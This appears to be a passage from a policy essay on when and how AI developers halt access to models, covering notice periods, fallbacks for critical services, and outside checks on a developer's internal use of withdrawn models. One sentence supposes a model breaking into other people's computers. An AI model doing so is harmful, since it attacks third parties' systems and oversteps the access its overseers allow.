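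The right amount of notice also depends on the reason for the halt. A developer can give months of warning if it is ending a contract because it distrusts the customer's new owner, but not if it discovers that its model is breaking into other people's computers. Published criteria should therefore tie the length of notice to the kind of danger, and an outside evaluator should be able to confirm which kind it is, or companies will describe commercial disputes as emergencies. Hospitals and power companies need a tested fallback in both cases, because continued access to the same model doesn't help if the model is the danger.

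None of these checks on halting would stop a small group from using a model that it has kept from everyone else. Preventing that calls for limits on internal use: records of who runs the model and why, approval by more than one person for the most dangerous work, and access for people whom the leaders cannot dismiss. A developer that withdraws a model because it is too dangerous for the public should have to justify its own staff's continued use to an outside body, with stronger reasons required the longer that use continues.
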